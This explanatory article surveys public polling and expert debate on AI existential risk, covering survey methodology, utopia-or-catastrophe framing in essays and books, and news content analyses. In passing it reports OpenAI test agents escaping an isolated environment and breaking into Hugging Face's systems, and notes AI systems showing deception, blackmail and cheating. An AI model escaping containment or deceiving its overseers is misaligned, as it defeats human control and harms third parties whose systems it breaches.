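# Is humanity at risk from AI? What the public and experts say, and how the question is framed

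## The question, its terms and how opinion on it is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Alan Turing wrote as early as 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. For decades, the subject was discussed mostly by philosophers, a few computer scientists and science fiction writers. It gained wide public attention in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed it.

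Pollsters have asked the public about the matter ever since, with very different results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27 per cent of American voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. A few months later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of American adults said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Both figures could be right, because the pollsters asked different questions of different people, and a "threat to humanity" can mean several things.

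### What "AI threatens humanity" can mean

The plainest meaning of a risk to humanity is that everyone could die. It can also mean permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose the ability to decide their own future because AI systems, or a small group controlling them, hold power that nobody can take back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition of existential risk covers both, since it includes the lasting destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

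A catastrophe is not existential if civilisation can recover from it, even if someone uses AI to design a virus that kills hundreds of millions of people. Social harms such as lost jobs, fraud, surveillance and false news are milder and far more familiar. The lines between these categories are not sharp. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that an existential catastrophe could also build up from many smaller disruptions that wear institutions down until they collapse, in which case today's social harms would be its early stages.

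These distinctions can greatly change the estimate that even a single person gives. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 per cent, and the chance that building it leads to human extinction at about 20 per cent. Quoting the first figure as his estimate of extinction would more than double it. People in the field use the term P(doom) for a person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A P(doom) means little unless the speaker specifies the outcome, the time frame and any conditions, such as whether the figure assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI.

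### Dual use, misuse and loss of control

A technology is dual-use if the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Officials first applied the term to goods with both civilian and military uses, whose export governments therefore control. For example, a centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. In its wider sense, the term also covers harmful uses that are not military. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps a chemist rule them out when looking for a medicine, but it would also help a poisoner choose one. Because both uses depend on the same capability, a developer cannot simply leave out the harmful one.

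The idea that AI is a neutral tool in good or bad hands closely fits misuse risk, which is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. But it leaves out loss-of-control risk, which is harm done by AI systems acting in ways their makers or users did not intend and cannot stop, because in that case no user has chosen the harmful end. People who describe AI this way may not notice the omission. The two risks also need different remedies. Screening customers may keep a dangerous system away from a terrorist, but it does nothing to stop a system from acting in unintended ways at a careful laboratory.

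Real events can be hard to classify. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended this and understood only afterwards that its own agents were responsible, but the agents were hardly impossible to stop. Some pollsters now ask separately about AI models acting on their own to harm people and about people using the models to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about the first danger and even more worry about the second.

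### Frames, framing effects and agenda-setting

A frame is the selection and emphasis that shape what an audience takes an issue to be about. For example, one reporter can present the Hugging Face break-in as a story of poor security at a company in a hurry, focusing on the company's managers, while another can present it as a story of machines escaping human control. Both accounts can be entirely accurate, but the first leads readers to think about negligence and liability, and the second about whether anyone should build such systems.

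A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how an issue or question is presented, with the facts held constant. For example, a surgeon can tell patients that ninety in a hundred survive an operation, or that ten in a hundred die of it. If more patients agree to the operation after hearing the first version, the difference is a framing effect, because both versions give the same information. But if people grow more worried after reading an article that taught them something new, the new information may be the cause rather than the framing.

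Agenda-setting concerns the amount of coverage more than its slant. For example, a month of daily front-page newspaper stories about AI could lead more people to name it among the country's most important issues without changing the proportion who think it dangerous.

### Who answers a poll

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from the population rather than letting them volunteer, and can therefore estimate how far chance alone may have shifted the result. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* describes the traditional method, in which a computer generates random telephone numbers, both listed and unlisted, and live interviewers call each unanswered number at least three times. A newer method is to recruit a standing panel at random, often by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and then question its members online.

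An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who signed up to take surveys. Pollsters weight the answers, counting some for more than others, so that the sample resembles the population. If men make up 40 per cent of a sample and 49 per cent of the country, each man's answer counts for about 1.2. Weighting corrects for traits the pollster has measured, such as age or education, but can miss others. This is a serious gap in surveys about AI, because people's use of AI is correlated with their opinion of it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of a randomly recruited panel, found that heavy users of AI were evenly divided on its effect on the United States over ten years (29 per cent positive, 29 per cent negative), while people who had not used it in the past month were far more negative (9 per cent positive, 54 per cent negative). A panel with too many enthusiastic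 computer users would make public opinion of AI look more favourable than it is, even if the panel matched the census by age and sex.

Opt-in panels also attract some people who click through without reading. The worst published example cited in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) comes from a question about the Holocaust. In an opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent did. A 17-point error would be larger than most of the differences that people argue over in polls on extinction. Some pollsters try to catch careless respondents. The think tank AIPI surveyed likely voters through web panels for *AI Toplines* (2026), and its weights took account of whether respondents had passed attention checks.

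Random selection has its own weakness, which is that most of the people selected never answer. For a survey in July 2026, AP-NORC (2026) reports a weighted household recruitment rate of 24.9 per cent and a completion rate of 29.7 per cent among the panel members invited, for a cumulative response rate of 7.4 per cent. If people who reply hold different views from those who do not, and weighting fails to remove the difference, the result is biased by an amount that cannot be calculated. Random selection still has an advantage over a volunteer panel, because the pollster chooses whom to approach instead of relying on people who volunteer.

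### The margin of error

The margin of error measures one thing only, the play of chance in who happened to be drawn. Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026 had 1,202 respondents and a published margin of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, a partisan outlet's summary of the pollster's figures. For a simple random sample of that size the calculation is

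1.96 × √(0.25 / 1202) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which represents an evenly divided public, the case in which results vary most by chance. With the factor 1.96, about 95 samples in 100 would fall within the range. For an answer that 10 per cent of people give, the formula gives a margin of about 1.7 points.

Quinnipiac's published margin of 3.5 points is larger than the 2.83 given by the simple formula because weighting makes some answers count for more than others, which leaves the sample with less information than its size suggests. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the design increase the variance. Since the margin is proportional to the square root of the variance, the design effect here is (3.5 / 2.83)², or about 1.5. Quinnipiac's 1,202 interviews were therefore about as precise as roughly 784 from a simple random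 sample. The method can be checked against a poll from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which publishes its design effect of 1.67. The simple formula gives 2.70 points for its 1,320 respondents, and multiplying that by the square root of 1.67 gives 3.49, compared with a published 3.48.

The next table applies the sum to that survey and several others, including an earlier one by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and an online poll of volunteers by Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2025).

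| Poll | Respondents | Simple margin (points) | Published margin (points) | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Ahed News, on Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll | 1,202 | 2.8 | 3.5 | about 1.5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, May 2026 | 1,316 | 2.7 | 3.4 | about 1.6 |
| AP-NORC, July 2026 | 1,165 | 2.9 | 3.7 | about 1.7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.48 | 1.67 (published) |
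| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | about 1.8 |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, October 2025 | 2,413 | 2.0 | 1.99 | about 1.0 |

The smallest margin in the table is the least reliable. Harvard CAPS/Harris weighted its volunteers on many characteristics, which must have reduced precision, but its margin is what the simple formula gives without allowing for weighting. The formula also assumes random selection, which the poll did not use. Even margins from the same pollster may not be comparable over time. Quinnipiac University Poll (2016) said it did not adjust its margins for the design effect, but it now does.

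When two separate polls each have a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 5 points (the square root of 3.5² + 3.5²), so a three-point rise from one month to the next may not reflect a real change in opinion. Smaller groups within a poll also have wider margins than the full sample. The Annenberg survey had two halves of about 650 people, each with a margin of close to 5 points.

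### What the wording does

Fox News (2026) warns in its method note that question wording and order can influence results on top of sampling error, and in polls about AI the answer options clearly matter too. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the 2026 figures that Roser collected, 37 per cent chose the middle answer and 9 per cent were more excited. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer, and 34 per cent chose good. The missing middle option may not explain the whole gap between 9 and 34 per cent, because one question is about feelings and the other about consequences. To isolate its effect, a pollster would have to ask a random half of a sample a question with a middle option and the other half the same question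 without it. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in both polls, so they seem to be better evidence that opinion leans negative than of how far it leans.

Agreement bias is the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, whether from politeness, haste or lack of a view. If a pollster asks whether people agree that AI will one day wipe out humanity, these respondents are counted as believing it, even though they would also have agreed that humanity will keep AI under control. A fairer question offers both statements and asks which comes closer to the respondent's view. The bias is probably larger for questions about extinction than for those about taxes or abortion, because extinction is a remote and unfamiliar danger on which many people have never formed an opinion.

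### Belief, concern and salience

The 27 and 73 per cent of the two American polls now look less contradictory. Calling extinction likely means estimating its probability, but a person can be concerned about a potential threat just by thinking it possible and disliking it, as people are concerned about house fires without expecting one. Roser reports the 73 per cent as the share of Americans who "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten human survival. This is a natural paraphrase, but Quinnipiac did not ask how large people thought the risk was, so we don't know whether they had in mind one chance in two or one in ten thousand.

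Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, as distinct from what the person believes about it. Pollsters measure it by asking people to choose among issues. The survey in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for instance, asked voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country, and then the second biggest, from sixteen options in random order. AI can rank low on such a list because people think it is harmless, or because they think it is terrible but distant and worry more about immediate problems such as rent.

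Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters suggests that the second explanation is common. While 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, only 6 per cent placed AI among their top two issues. Of all voters, 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both, or some 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely. On these figures, people who expect AI to end humanity are hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading political issue. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their lives. That may be right, but many of those who answered "likely" may not have meant it very seriously, and a single poll of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

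### Mean and median

Surveys of experts usually ask for a probability, and whoever reports the results then has to summarise hundreds of answers in one figure. Suppose seven people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 30 and 90 per cent. The median, the middle answer when they are ranked, is 5 per cent. The mean, the sum divided by the number of answers, is 137 / 7, or about 20 per cent. Five of the seven gave a figure below the mean. Without the 90 per cent answer, the mean would fall to about 8 per cent and the median to 3 per cent.

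The mean and median differ because probabilities cannot go below zero. When most answers are near the bottom of the scale, any extreme answers must be high, and they pull the mean up. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, for example, the mean was 14.4 per cent and the median 5. The median better represents the typical respondent's view. Someone who is deciding how much to spend on precautions, and who trusts each expert's estimate equally, has more reason to use the mean, because it counts high estimates in proportion to their size. Neither figure shows how much respondents disagree, such as when one says 0 and another says 90.

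## How essays, books and films present AI as a choice between utopia and catastrophe

The utopia-or-catastrophe frame presents AI's future as a choice between a very good outcome and a very bad one, with little between them. Writers and film-makers who use it describe quite different good and bad outcomes. They also disagree about what the choice is. Some see it as how to research or regulate AI, and others as whether anyone should build superhuman AI at all.

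### The open letter of 2015

An early, mild version of the frame appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from a non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival. The signatories wrote that AI might make it possible to eradicate disease and poverty, but described the downside only as "pitfalls", which they didn't explain. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter on 11 January as a call for research into making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. More than 11,000 people have signed it.

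The vagueness was useful because Max Tegmark, the physicist who circulated the letter, wanted common ground between researchers who thought superhuman AI could threaten everyone's survival and researchers who thought one-sided press coverage was giving their field a bad name. "Pitfalls" could mean a self-driving car that crashes or a machine that nobody can control, and a longer document attached to the letter discussed both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now want a worldwide ban on superhuman AI, signed the letter. So did Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed fears that such AI threatens human survival, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of AI runs on.

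The signatories wanted researchers to pursue the benefits and avoid the dangers at the same time, and did not claim that middling outcomes were unlikely. The Future of Life Institute has since published sharper texts. Its 2025 statement, which more than 134,000 people signed, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The institute's summary of a March 2026 declaration says that "humanity faces a fork". On one path, companies replace people in ever more roles and power gathers in unaccountable institutions. On the other, AI strengthens human abilities and communities. The summary does not mention extinction on either path, so the bad outcome has changed even within one organisation's publications.

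### Hopes paired with fears

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, traces the idea of intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, around 800 BCE. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life free of work but fear that nobody will need them. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then have no use for one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines providing it will turn on them. Cave and Dihal think the difference between the hope and the fear in each pair depends on control.

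Dihal's explanation for why hopes for AI are paired with fears is that a machine able to fulfil the hopes would need humanlike qualities, and those qualities would let it choose not to. This fits the fear of an uprising very well, but it doesn't explain the fear of losing one's job, which comes true when a machine does exactly what its owner wants.

In 2019 Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported in *Scary Robots* how the British public reacted to the eight ideas. They questioned 1,078 members of an online market-research panel and weighted the answers to match the population. The 15 per cent who had not heard of AI, or were unsure, answered no further questions. The rest read each idea as a one-sentence scenario, in random order, and rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited, and used the same cut-offs for a question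 about whether each scenario was likely to come true.

| Scenario: what AI might do | Had heard of it (%) | Excited (%) | Concerned (%) | Likely (%) | Unlikely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: let people live forever | 19 | 25 | 21 | 19 | 28 |
| Fear: make people more machine than human | 13 | 8 | 38 | 12 | 30 |
| Hope: make daily life easier | 53 | 29 | 13 | 48 | 5 |
| Fear: replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55 | 8 | 51 | 35 | 12 |
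| Hope: become the perfect friend | 16 | 11 | 30 | 18 | 26 |
| Fear: make people prefer AI to human company | 20 | 8 | 51 | 18 | 25 |
| Hope: strengthen military power with smarter weapons | 30 | 17 | 34 | 42 | 7 |
| Fear: let computers become more powerful than people | 44 | 7 | 45 | 30 | 16 |

Only two of the four hopes drew more excitement than concern. The perfect friend drew nearly three times as much concern as excitement, although its description was entirely favourable. Cave and colleagues infer that many people see the same scenario, such as machines taking over human roles, behind both the hopeful and the fearful version, and have their own reaction to it whichever version they read. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it directly, because every respondent saw both versions. The military scenario is also a poor measure of hope, because many people dislike smarter weapons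 whoever owns them. The researchers acknowledge that two of the fears overlapped in wording, because both mentioned human relationships.

The table leaves out respondents whom the researchers counted as neither excited nor concerned, because they chose a score from 4 to 7 or gave none. They made up between 41 and 59 per cent of respondents, depending on the scenario. A large part of the British public apparently did not react to AI in extreme terms, even when the scenario was extreme.

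About 62 per cent of respondents also disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Writers who say that humanity must choose between two futures tend not to say who would choose.

In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, one researcher says that fiction has influenced science as much as science has influenced fiction. The UK survey offers little evidence that films or other fiction directly affect how the public sees AI. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 14 mentioned fiction, and only two of those named *The Terminator*. But a quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, and people may absorb an image without remembering where it came from.

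### A good future with risks in the way

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written a long essay on each side of the choice. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the world that might follow "if everything goes right". Amodei starts from "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks, field by field, how much extra intelligence would help and what else would hold progress back. The limits he identifies include the time that experiments on living cells take, a possible lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, people's laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

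He expects the largest gains in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, he thinks biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. The results he lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

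Amodei is much less confident about economics and politics. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. For economic growth in the developing world he offers a "dream scenario" of 20 per cent a year. Starting from his figure of $2,000 a person for sub-Saharan Africa, and ignoring population growth, ten years at that rate would give

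2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $12,400,

or about a sixth of his figure for the United States today. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, and he notes that it could help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. One of the best-known descriptions of an AI utopia therefore includes a good deal of inequality and leaves the form of government open.

His argument is still structured much like the frame. He calls the risks "the only thing standing between us and" a fundamentally positive future, which implies that the future will be good once people have dealt with them. He also regards the basic development of AI as seemingly inevitable, but thinks people can greatly change how likely the risks are.

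Amodei turned to those dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and ten times as fast as everyone else, appear somewhere in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to worry that these people were hostile, that terrorists would use some of them, or that a dictator or company would use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put everyone else out of work, and the speed of change might destabilise society. These catastrophes are very different, because most people would survive mass unemployment, terrible as it would be.

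Amodei thinks AI systems could turn on people, but he doesn't think it's inevitable. To those who say it can't happen because developers train AI systems to obey, he answers that these systems have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. He also rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. He considers this argument vague and reliant on hidden assumptions, and says AI behaviour has repeatedly surprised people who reasoned about it from first principles. He thinks the odds are good if people act carefully, and he expects a "hugely better world" afterwards.

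The metaphor in his title presents a long run of separate AI problems as one passage with one result. People go through adolescence once, cannot skip it, and come out as adults if they survive. Amodei calls the passage inevitable, though in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow its pace. Journalists emphasized different parts of the essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world, while mentioning that Amodei was optimistic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for the remedies than for the warnings.

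### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, leave out utopia almost entirely in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

The argument starts from how developers make modern AI, which is by adjusting billions of numbers until a system performs well, without understanding what most of the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares call this growing a system rather than building it. Such training rewards behaviour but cannot directly install a goal, so the system ends up with drives that only roughly match what its developers wanted. They compare it with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness by favouring those who ate energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners with no energy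 in them. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly skewed drives would take the matter and energy that people need to live, even if it hated no one, and that people would be unable to stop it. Nobody would survive the first serious failure, so developers could not learn from it as they normally do.

Amodei argues against pessimists that real models inherit a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect many strange preferences rather than a single goal. They disagree with Amodei about whether a very powerful system with such preferences would leave room for people, and experience with weaker systems may not settle that.

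The book also reduces the choice to whether to build the technology at all, because Yudkowsky and Soares think careful and careless companies would get the same result. They propose an international treaty to halt the work, with monitoring of advanced chips and, as a last resort, military force against data centres that break the rules. Researchers later used a Harvard event based on the book to study whether such arguments change people's minds.

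The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, gives both sides more equal attention. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what world his child will live in. He interviews people who fear the end of humanity, people who expect abundance, and the heads of leading AI companies. An "apocaloptimist" is frightened and hopeful at once. The term presents the middle position as a mix of feelings and leaves out the possibility that AI will be less extraordinary than either side expects.

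### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, take that possibility seriously in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They object that utopians and pessimists both treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They argue that people can and should treat it as a tool they control.

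Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on how slowly new technology spreads. A laboratory may invent a better method in months, but companies then have to build useful products with it, and customers have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first because they kept the layout they had used for steam. They took decades to redesign their buildings and train their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes can kill and regulators demand evidence. They argue that a system that tried to seize power would first have had to be shown to be reliable in less important jobs. They still worry about inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy. They recommend resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the harm when something goes wrong.

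OpenAI agents have since broken into Hugging Face and done damage, even though they had no important job and had not earned anyone's trust. This weakens the argument that careful deployment is enough, though it is little evidence of how quickly AI will change the economy. The damage also fell far short of a catastrophe, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect in a world with several layers of defence.

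In late 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress ending in possible extinction, published a list of points they agreed on. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built AI that could do almost everything people do, and that such AI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. So the main disagreement between the two camps is whether and when that capability will arrive.

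### Doom as a sales pitch

Other critics think the extremes are mostly marketing. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise salvation and people who predict doom make the same exaggerated claim about what the machines can do. Investors who hear that a company's product might end the world may conclude that it is very powerful. Bender and Hanna think such claims also draw attention away from present harms such as surveillance, bad working conditions and unreliable automated decisions.

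In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres trace both the utopian and catastrophic views of AI to a common source. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their followers fund and staff both the companies racing to build general AI and the groups warning about it. They prefer systems built for one defined purpose, because engineers can properly test those.

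Amodei is an obvious target for criticism because he warns about a technology that his company sells. Quartz described his 2026 essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". In 2024, he had said that he seldom talked about AI's benefits, partly because company leaders who do so can sound like propagandists. Warning about its risks also invites suspicion.

The charge is too broad to explain everyone's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product, so they are unlikely to be promoting it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had no AI company when they wrote their warnings, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bender and Hanna could reply that companies profit as much from sincere warnings as from cynical ones. That may be true, but it would not show that the warnings are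 wrong.

The common history that Gebru and Torres describe doesn't settle the matter either. Two groups can share an exaggerated belief, or they can share a correct one and disagree about what to do. Gebru and Torres's criticism of general systems is harder to dismiss. If engineers cannot say what a system is for, they will have difficulty testing whether it is safe. People who fear extinction have reason to agree with that criticism.

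### Would powerful AI make the future extreme?

Presenting AI as a choice between utopia and catastrophe can be defended without hype. AI can be used for good or harm, so a system that could do almost everything would magnify both. The more capable AI becomes, the harder it is to see why the result should be only slightly better or worse than today.

In a toy model of this reasoning, the outcome is *s* × *x*, where *s* is the power of AI and *x* is a number between −1 and 1 that represents how well its use serves people. The model assumes that every value of *x* is equally likely, and an outcome counts as middling if it falls between −1 and 1. All outcomes are middling when *s* is 1, half are when *s* is 2, and one in ten is when *s* is 10.

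Critics can dispute *s* in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions will hold back AI's practical power for decades, however clever the software is. Amodei replies that AI's abilities have improved smoothly for a decade and that, if this continues, which he admits it may not, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. His own list of obstacles to progress partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because even a brilliant system may have to wait for a clinical trial. But he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time.

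The other weak point is *x*, because a single number stands for everything that governments, companies and users decide. Suppose instead that the outcome depends on 100 independent decisions, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. The total could range from −100 to 100, but it would fall between −20 and 20 about 96% of the time. A single decision with the same stakes would always give −100 or 100. Middling futures become likely again if many people make independent choices whose successes and mistakes partly cancel out.

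Defenders of the frame would say that the choices are linked, because a few companies train similar systems by similar methods, so one flaw could turn up everywhere at once. Some mistakes are also permanent. If each of 100 steps carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). This is a strong reply, but it supports only the catastrophe half of the frame. Extinction would end the series of decisions, whereas a cure for cancer would not prevent a disaster ten years later. The calculation also assumes that the risk at each step stays the same, but people may learn from smaller accidents and reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that with superintelligence there may be no smaller accidents of the right kind to learn from.

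Mixed outcomes also fit poorly into a choice between utopia and catastrophe. AI might cure most diseases under a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. That could count as an existential catastrophe, although a person whose child had survived cancer might not describe it that way. Defenders of the frame can label every such case a utopia or a catastrophe, but the labels then become less useful for describing what life would be like.

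Specialists divide the subject in other ways too. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identifies three main debates: how developers create AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it. The third includes the argument over whether to speed AI up or slow it down. The paper also warns that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on familiar frames.

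Researchers can avoid presenting a choice between utopia and catastrophe by asking about outcomes separately. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) uses 71 short scenarios, including "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Someone can then expect both new jobs and hostile machines, just as many AI researchers expect good results overall while giving extinction some probability. The drawback is that a list treats the outcomes as unconnected, even though human extinction would make the number of new jobs irrelevant.

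## What studies of thousands of news articles find about coverage of AI

In a content analysis, researchers collect news articles, write rules for labelling them, have people or software apply the rules, and count the results. A story about fraudsters who clone a grandmother's voice, for example, would count as negative in tone, as crime by topic and as misuse by type of risk. It would not count as a story about human extinction, so a finding that AI coverage has become more negative doesn't mean that journalists are writing more about extinction.

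When people label articles, two of them usually label the same sample separately, and the researcher checks how often they agree. Researchers use software for large collections. Older programs count words from lists of positive and negative terms, or group words that tend to occur together. These programs cost little to run but can miss the meaning of a sentence such as "AI kills cancer cells". In newer studies, researchers ask a language model to read each article and answer a question about it, so the results depend heavily on the exact wording of the question.

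### Early optimism and the change after ChatGPT

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined 30 years of New York Times articles and found that their discussion of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Discussion grew sharply from 2009. Worries about ethics, jobs and loss of control of AI grew in later years, as did hopes for AI in healthcare and education. An average of tone would hide much of this change because the rising hopes and fears partly cancel out.

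*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises other early studies with similar results. Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal found that reporting was mostly positive between 1956 and 2018, and Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues found that AI coverage in five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 was mainly about business and technology. However, much of this history depends on the New York Times, which was the main source in six of the most comprehensive studies before ChatGPT, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024).

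In *Where Exactly Between Utopia and Dystopia?* (2024), Hannes Cools, Baldwin Van Gorp and Michael Opgenhaffen looked for utopian and dystopian portrayals of AI in American newspapers. Piper and Pearman's *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) describes the result as a shift between a utopian "helping hand" frame and a dystopian "Frankenstein" frame. Together these resemble the utopia-or-catastrophe frame. But where an essay can present the two as a choice, a newspaper reader may come across them in separate articles, such as one about a medical breakthrough and another, days later, about a dangerous machine.

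Ryazanov and colleagues studied how news coverage of AI changed after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch. The number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month. The researchers used software to identify the kind of situation each word evokes. For example, "warn" evokes a situation with a speaker and a topic. Linguists also call these situations frames, but they are much narrower than news frames.

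The share of articles with at least one reference to danger, including crime, weapons and deception, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. This increase is hard to interpret because the average article also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times, up from 8.8) and so had more chances to include such a reference. A better measure is the share of danger among all the situations the software identified, which rose by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, while the share for warnings tripled.

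A sentence about danger can describe AI as a protection against it, as when a program catches fraudsters. To see how often AI was the danger, two people read 400 of these sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's.

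Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. Some of it probably reflects events rather than a new mood among journalists. Chatbots gave people new ways to cheat and deceive, and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI in the spring of 2023. The earlier optimism also needs some qualification. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, analysed coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. It found more nuanced and critical reporting than complaints about media hype usually suggest, although ChatGPT clearly fascinated journalists.

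### What moral does a story about AI carry?

Piper and Pearman compared the lesson of each story across four regions, using 12 English-language outlets. Four were North American (the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail), and the rest came from China, India and the Middle East. A database search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" found 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024, but many were not about AI, including some about Air India.

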